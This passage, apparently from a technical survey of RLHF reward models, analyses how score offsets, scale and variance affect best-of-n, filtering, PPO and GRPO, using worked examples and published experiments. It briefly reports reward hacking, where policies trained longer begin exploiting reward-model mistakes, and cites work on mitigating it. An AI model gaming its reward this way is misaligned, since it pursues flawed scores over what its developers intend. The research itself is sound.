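$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

The second factor is positive for words that Llama favours. It has the form of a reward because, up to a scale and a prompt offset, it is the reward needed to turn Gemma into Llama. The first factor gives little weight to words that neither model would use. For the "greatest thing" prompt, "Freedom" had the highest value in the shared vocabulary and "Love" had the second lowest, just above a piece of formatting code. "Freedom" had a higher value than "Love" in all 21 comparisons between Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models of various sizes.

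All these rankings compare answers to the same prompt, so prompt offsets can't explain them. Random variation between runs probably doesn't explain the overall pattern either, because the pattern appears in models from several developers, over many prompts, and in the base models themselves. The finding that the data source matters little is harder to judge. Christian and colleagues used fixed random seeds and report no repeated runs, so they can't say how much the gap would vary by chance. Skywork and Unified Feedback are also both broad collections, and two sources as different as the helpful and harmless parts of HH-RLHF might have had a larger effect.

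The tests use single words, which rarely occur as complete answers in preference data. A reward model therefore has few relevant comparisons to learn from and relies on what the base model already associates with each word. The base model probably has less influence on scores for the detailed answers that preference data mostly contain. Christian and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which longer answers showed similar patterns, but regard that evidence as preliminary.

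### Noise, disagreement and training

Reward models can differ because of errors in the labels, real differences between the people who gave them, or the training itself, and these causes have different observable effects.

Random labelling errors mostly narrow the spread of rewards. If 90% of people prefer one response and a fifth of the labels are then replaced by coin flips, 82% of the labels will favour that response. The reward difference that best fits the labels falls from 2.2 to 1.5, but the preferred response still gets the higher reward. Models trained on datasets with different error rates will therefore learn different spreads but, with enough data, the same rankings. In a small dataset, errors can also reverse the order of close pairs, which is one reason why models trained on different samples disagree.

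Some of the disagreement in HH-RLHF may be random. Bai and colleagues found that, on about 320 comparisons, their largest reward model agreed with Anthropic's researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, although it was trained only on the crowdworkers' choices. A model that averages over many workers' choices would do this if some of their disagreement with the researchers was random. The difference and the sample were both small.

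Real disagreement among raters doesn't shrink as data accumulate, and the rewards depend on who gives the labels. Munos and colleagues describe three types of people comparing three responses. Each type has a firm preference on one pair and is indifferent on the other two, and the three firm preferences form a cycle. Suppose the second and third types are equally common. If the first type makes up slightly less than a third of the raters, the first response gets the highest reward. If it makes up slightly more than a third, the second response does, and a policy that only maximises the reward would switch completely from the first response to the second.

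The practical danger is smaller than the example suggests, because the responses' rewards are almost equal near the switching point. A policy penalized for drifting from its starting point would change only slightly. Larger and more systematic differences are a more realistic concern. In Gopinadh and colleagues' experiment, for example, the majority's preferences dominated even without label noise.

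Training affects rewards most where the data give little guidance. It determines the prompt offsets and how the model ranks responses unlike those in the data, such as a good answer to the wrong question, a one-word answer, or the output of a policy late in reinforcement learning. More comparisons of the usual kind may not help with these cases, but Shen and colleagues improved consistency by adding the missing kind of comparison.

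For ordinary pairs, the evidence does not show whether margins vary most with the training run, the dataset or the base model, because each study varied one factor and held the others fixed or left them uncontrolled. Separating their effects would require fully retraining several models for every combination of dataset and base model, then scoring the same pairs with all of them. If ten or more people also judged each pair, researchers could compare the variation in margins from each factor with how much people disagreed.

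## When score level and spread change the trained policy

Two reward models can give very different scores and still produce the same policy, depending on how the developer uses the scores. Best-of-n depends only on how the scores rank the responses to each prompt, so adding an offset or changing the scale doesn't affect it. The same is true when a developer builds preference pairs for DPO from the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt. Reinforcement learning and filtering also depend on other properties of the scores.

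### The best policy for a given set of scores

In reinforcement learning, developers usually maximise the average score minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{ref}(\cdot|x)\big)\Big]$$

Here π is the policy and π<sub>ref</sub> the starting model. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. As *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) notes, the best policy has a closed formula for any reward function:

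$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{ref}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'}\pi_{ref}(y'|x)\,e^{r(x,y')/\beta}$$

An offset *c*(*x*) multiplies both the numerator and every term of *Z*(*x*) by *e*<sup>*c*(*x*)/β</sup>, so the factor cancels. Multiplying all scores by *k* turns *r*/β into *kr*/β, which is the same as dividing β by *k*.

Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give either of the two recipes that score 4.0 and 3.0, and β is 1. The best policy gives the higher-scoring recipe 73% of the time. Adding 100 to both scores doesn't change that share, but doubling both scores raises it to 88%, as halving β would.

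An offset adds the average of *c*(*x*) over the training prompts to the objective. The policy can't change that average, even if it uses the same weights for all prompts, because it doesn't affect which prompts it is trained on. This is a reason to doubt Ouyang and colleagues' expectation that a policy will favour whichever kind of data has the higher scores. The policy can change the average if the developer adds up the scores of several turns in a conversation, because each reply then affects the next prompt and its offset.

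Differences in spread between categories affect a shared network. Doubling all the scores in one category has the same effect as halving β for that category and counting each of its prompts twice.

Offsets can also affect training through normalisation, because an offset on one prompt can change the margin on another. Ziegler and colleagues divide scores by their standard deviation over the whole prompt distribution, which reflects differences in level between prompts. For the recipe and lock scores, this shrinks the recipe margin from 1 to 0.46. If an offset of 4 raises the lock scores to the recipes' level, the standard deviation falls from 2.15 to 0.79 and the recipe margin becomes 1.26, which is 2.7 times as large.

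### Offsets as noise

Training can't compute the average score exactly, so it samples responses and adjusts the policy after each batch. Suppose one adjustable number controls which of two recipes the policy gives, and each recipe currently has a 50% probability. REINFORCE, the basic method, multiplies the score of the sampled recipe by the slope of its log-probability, which is 0.5 for the better recipe and −0.5 for the worse. A positive update makes the better recipe more likely.

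| Treatment of the scores | Update if the better recipe comes up | Update if the worse one does | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.0 | −1.5 | 0.25 |
| Offset of +100 | 52.0 | −51.5 | 0.25 |
| Subtract a learned baseline of 2.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| Subtract the prompt's mean | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Subtract the mean, divide by the standard deviation | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The offset of 100 leaves the average update at 0.25 but makes individual updates much noisier. Reducing the standard error to the size of the average update would take about 43,000 samples, compared with 49 for the original scores. Developers therefore subtract a baseline from the scores. *MMR1* (2025), a paper on training models that handle images and text, notes that any baseline that depends only on the prompt leaves the average update unchanged.

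RLOO and a similar method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), calculate the baseline from a group of responses to the same prompt, so any offset those responses share cancels exactly. GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which removes the effect of scale. Under GRPO, the recipe and lock prompts both give updates of 0.5, even though their margins are 1 and 2.

Because GRPO removes scale, if eight responses differ by only a few hundredths of a point, perhaps by chance, it gives those differences as much weight as differences of several points. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) guards against this kind of amplification in a method that uses scores to steer text as the model generates it. One version caps a prompt's reshaped rewards at 1.5 times the range of its sampled scores or at a global limit, whichever is lower.

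Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older and widely used method, learns its baseline with a second network, the critic. The critic predicts the score from the prompt and the text so far, so it has to learn every prompt's offset. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) reports that the critic's predictions often track the scores poorly early in training. Much of the variance in the scores then passes into the updates, which makes PPO harder to stabilise. For the recipe and lock scores, a critic that predicts the same average for both prompts leaves the full variance of 4.625 in the updates, while one that has learned the two levels leaves 0.625. Differences in level can therefore slow or destabilise PPO even though they don't change the optimal policy.

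### One cut-off for every prompt

Filtering with a fixed cut-off does not subtract a baseline from the scores, so offsets and scale both change which responses are kept. Keeping the top-scoring half of all responses instead would remove the effect of a common scale, but not the effect of offsets that differ between prompts.

Ouyang and colleagues report that the harmless part of HH-RLHF scores 2.9 points lower on average than the helpful part, which gives a sense of the size of the problem. The table compares three rules that each keep about half the replies. The first two rows assume that the parts are equally large and that scores within each group of replies are bell-shaped with a standard deviation of 2, which is a guess based on the published plots. The last row uses the model's reported accuracy.

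| Rule | Helpful, chosen | Helpful, rejected | Harmless, chosen | Harmless, rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep scores above −3.26 | 83% | 69% | 33% | 16% |
| Subtract each category's mean, keep scores above 0 | 59% | 41% | 61% | 39% |
| Keep the higher-scoring reply to each prompt | 74% | 26% | 73% | 27% |

With a single score cut-off, a rejected helpful reply is twice as likely to be kept as a chosen harmless one, and only about a quarter of the remaining data comes from the harmless part. Subtracting category means restores the balance but still discards about 40% of the chosen replies, because prompts within a category also differ in score level. Selecting within each prompt does best by this measure, but it always keeps one reply per prompt, even when both are bad.

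### Small spreads and slow learning

The formula for the best policy describes the result of training run to completion. With β at 0.05, a common default, that policy would favour the better recipe by about 485 million to one. Developers usually stop training long before that point, so the speed of learning matters too.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that a small spread within prompts limits this speed. They measure the spread by reward variance, which is the variance of scores among the responses the policy is likely to give to a prompt. In the recipe example, the average update is a quarter of the margin, so a margin of 0.001 would give an update of only 0.00025, even though the reward model ranks the recipes correctly.

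Their main theorem concerns the time *t* that training needs to raise the expected reward on a prompt by a given amount:

$$t \;\ge\; C \cdot V^{-1/3}$$

*V* is the average reward variance over the training prompts at the start of training, and *C* depends on the size of the improvement, β, the length of the responses and the network. Cutting *V* by a factor of 1,000 raises the minimum time tenfold. The bound applies whether the improvement is in the reward model's scores or in the true reward, and the reward model's accuracy doesn't appear in it. Low variance makes both the gradient and the higher derivatives small, so the gradient can't grow quickly.

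The theorem assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps, and it gives only a minimum learning time, so high variance allows fast learning but doesn't guarantee it. For basic REINFORCE without a KL penalty, however, *MMR1* shows that the expected improvement from a prompt is at least proportional to its reward variance. Its training method therefore favours prompts with varied rewards.

Razin and colleagues tested the theory using ArmoRM as a stand-in for the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of UltraFeedback responses and responses from the policy, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. They made a sixth by dividing the true reward's scores by 1,000 on half of the prompts, which keeps the ranking of responses to each prompt correct. The table shows three of the five trained models, the sixth model, and the true reward.

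| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, shrunk on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

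Training on the shrunken reward raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training on less accurate models did. For roughly the first pass through the prompts, one of the trained reward models worked better than the true reward itself. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the trained reward models and sometimes fell, as the policy began to exploit their mistakes.

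After half a pass through the prompts, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true reward across the six reward models. In four further sets of experiments, with a smaller policy and other changes, the correlation was between 0.26 and 0.41. With six models, a correlation needs to be about 0.81 to reach the usual threshold for significance. Variance correlated more strongly with gains in the reward model's own scores, at 0.66 to 0.98. There is therefore good evidence that variance speeds up gains in those scores, but weaker evidence that it helps with the true reward.

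Results with four published reward models fit this reading. RM-Gemma-2B was the least accurate of the four on the policy's responses and had the highest variance for every policy. It produced the largest gains in its own scores, but not in the true reward.

### What the variance experiments separate

The reward variances in the table depend on score levels as well as on spread within prompts. Razin and colleagues first normalised each reward model's scores to a variance of 1 over ten responses to each of 500 prompts, so each reported figure is roughly the share of the model's total variance that lies within prompts. For the true reward, that share is 26%, and the other 74% comes from differences in level between prompts. A model's figure can be low because its margins are small or because its score levels vary widely between prompts.

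They also normalised the rewards so that every reward model had the same average variance within prompts. The variances from before normalisation still had a correlation of 0.94 with gains in the reward models' own scores. The theorem's *V* can't explain this, because it was now the same for every model. One possible reason is that the shrunken reward still gave almost no signal on half its prompts.

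The true reward and its shrunken version rank responses identically, so comparing them is the cleanest test of spread. But dividing the scores by 1,000 on half the prompts nearly removes those prompts from training, so the test shows the harm of a spread that is very uneven between prompts, rather than of a small spread overall. GRPO would undo the shrinking almost completely because it divides by each group's standard deviation. Razin and colleagues did not test this, since they used GRPO only with the published reward models.

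Multiplying all scores by a constant did not change the trends in their preliminary experiments. They point out that this also multiplies the noise in the updates. Their optimiser, Adam, is probably another reason, because it divides each update by the typical size of recent ones.

### Reshaping scores during training

Yang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase*, try to use the theorem to speed up GRPO. Their method spreads the scores of a group of responses to one prompt as far apart as possible within fixed limits, without reversing their order or changing their weighted mean. If four equally likely responses score 0.6, 0.2, 0 and −0.4 and the limits are −1 and 1, the new scores are 1, 1, −0.6 and −1. The variance rises from 0.13 to 0.83, but the best two responses are now tied.

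In four runs per setting with each of two reward models, the method reached a higher true reward than ordinary GRPO in the same number of steps. Higher variance can't be the direct cause, because GRPO then divides the scores by their standard deviation. In the example, GRPO turns the original scores into 1.39, 0.28, −0.28 and −1.39, and the reshaped ones into 0.99, 0.99, −0.77 and −1.21. Both sets have a variance of 1, but their shapes differ, and the reshaped scores encourage the second-best response as strongly as the best.

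Other researchers reduce the spread. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue that rewards should be bounded, rise quickly at first and then level off. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), replaces a score *r* with σ(*r* − *r<sub>ref</sub>*), where *r<sub>ref</sub>* is the score of a reference response to the same prompt. The result is the predicted probability that the response will be preferred to the reference. Unlike the earlier transformation that takes the logarithm of this probability, PAR compresses very low scores as well as very high ones.

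One study trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 policy with PPO on UltraFeedback and compared several ways of reshaping the same reward model's scores. The table gives length-controlled win rates against the starting policy after one pass through the training data.

| Reward used in PPO | Win rate |
| --- | --- |
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Subtract the running mean, divide by the running standard deviation | 0.03% |
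| Clip to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0% |
| Rescale to between 0 and 1 using the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Logarithm of the probability of beating a reference score | 47.6% |
| PAR | 70.8% |

The second and fourth rows give the best comparison for judging the effect of spread. At any point in training, both are linear transformations of the same scores, so they have the same ranking and relative margins and differ only in scale and in a constant common to all prompts. Yet one policy collapsed and the other improved greatly. Rewards between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.5, so the KL penalty was at least twice as strong relative to the rewards, and probably several times as strong. In a separate test, raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 also improved the win rate.

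Fu and colleagues think the critic is an important part of the explanation because it predicts very large rewards poorly. They found that PAR made less difference with GRPO, which has no critic. But GRPO also removes scale, so we would expect a smaller effect even if the critic played no role. Clipping failed, which shows that a limit that moves with the running mean isn't enough.

A developer who stops training early gains less from PAR than the win rates suggest. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR improves the best checkpoint only slightly and mainly keeps the policy good for longer. On HH-RLHF, two larger policies eventually collapsed when trained with raw scores, but a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy improved steadily with or without PAR.

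PAR also shows how prompt levels can affect reinforcement learning. Without a reference score, the sigmoid turns the recipe scores of 4.0 and 3.0 into 0.98 and 0.95, a margin of 0.03. The lock scores of 0.5 and −1.5 become 0.62 and 0.18, a margin of 0.44. The lock's margin was twice the recipe's before the sigmoid and is about 15 times as large after it, because the recipe scores lie on the flat part of the curve. Fu and colleagues found that versions with a reference score consistently achieved higher win rates than versions without one. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes the training of a family of reasoning models, also centres rewards first, subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation before bounding them between −1 and 1.

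### Which claims hold for which use

In best-of-n and in reinforcement learning with group baselines, only score differences between responses to the same prompt matter. But a prompt's overall score level, though meaningless in itself, can change training when developers use a critic, normalise scores over the whole dataset or apply a nonlinear function to uncentred scores.

Ouyang and colleagues' argument for evening out score levels is strongest for filtering. In reinforcement learning, a difference in score spread between helpful and harmless data is a more direct concern than a difference in level. Of these uses, only filtering needs absolute judgements, and only if the aim is to keep responses above a fixed standard of quality.

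The spread of reward scores matters in PPO because their scale affects both the KL penalty and the critic. GRPO removes differences in scale between prompts, but the relative spacing of scores within a group still affects the trained policy.

None of the policy experiments varies level, spread and ranking accuracy separately. The fairness losses of Ouyang and colleagues, the regularisation of Hong and colleagues and the extra training of Shen and colleagues all change how the reward model ranks responses, so their policy results can't isolate the effect of the score distribution. A direct test would be fairly easy, because developers can alter the scores after training the reward model. They could add an offset to all harmless prompts in one version and double the harmless scores in another, without changing any ranking. Training several policies on each version, with both PPO and GRPO, would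 show whether lower scores for harmless data make a policy less harmless. According to the derivations above, the offset should make no difference with GRPO.
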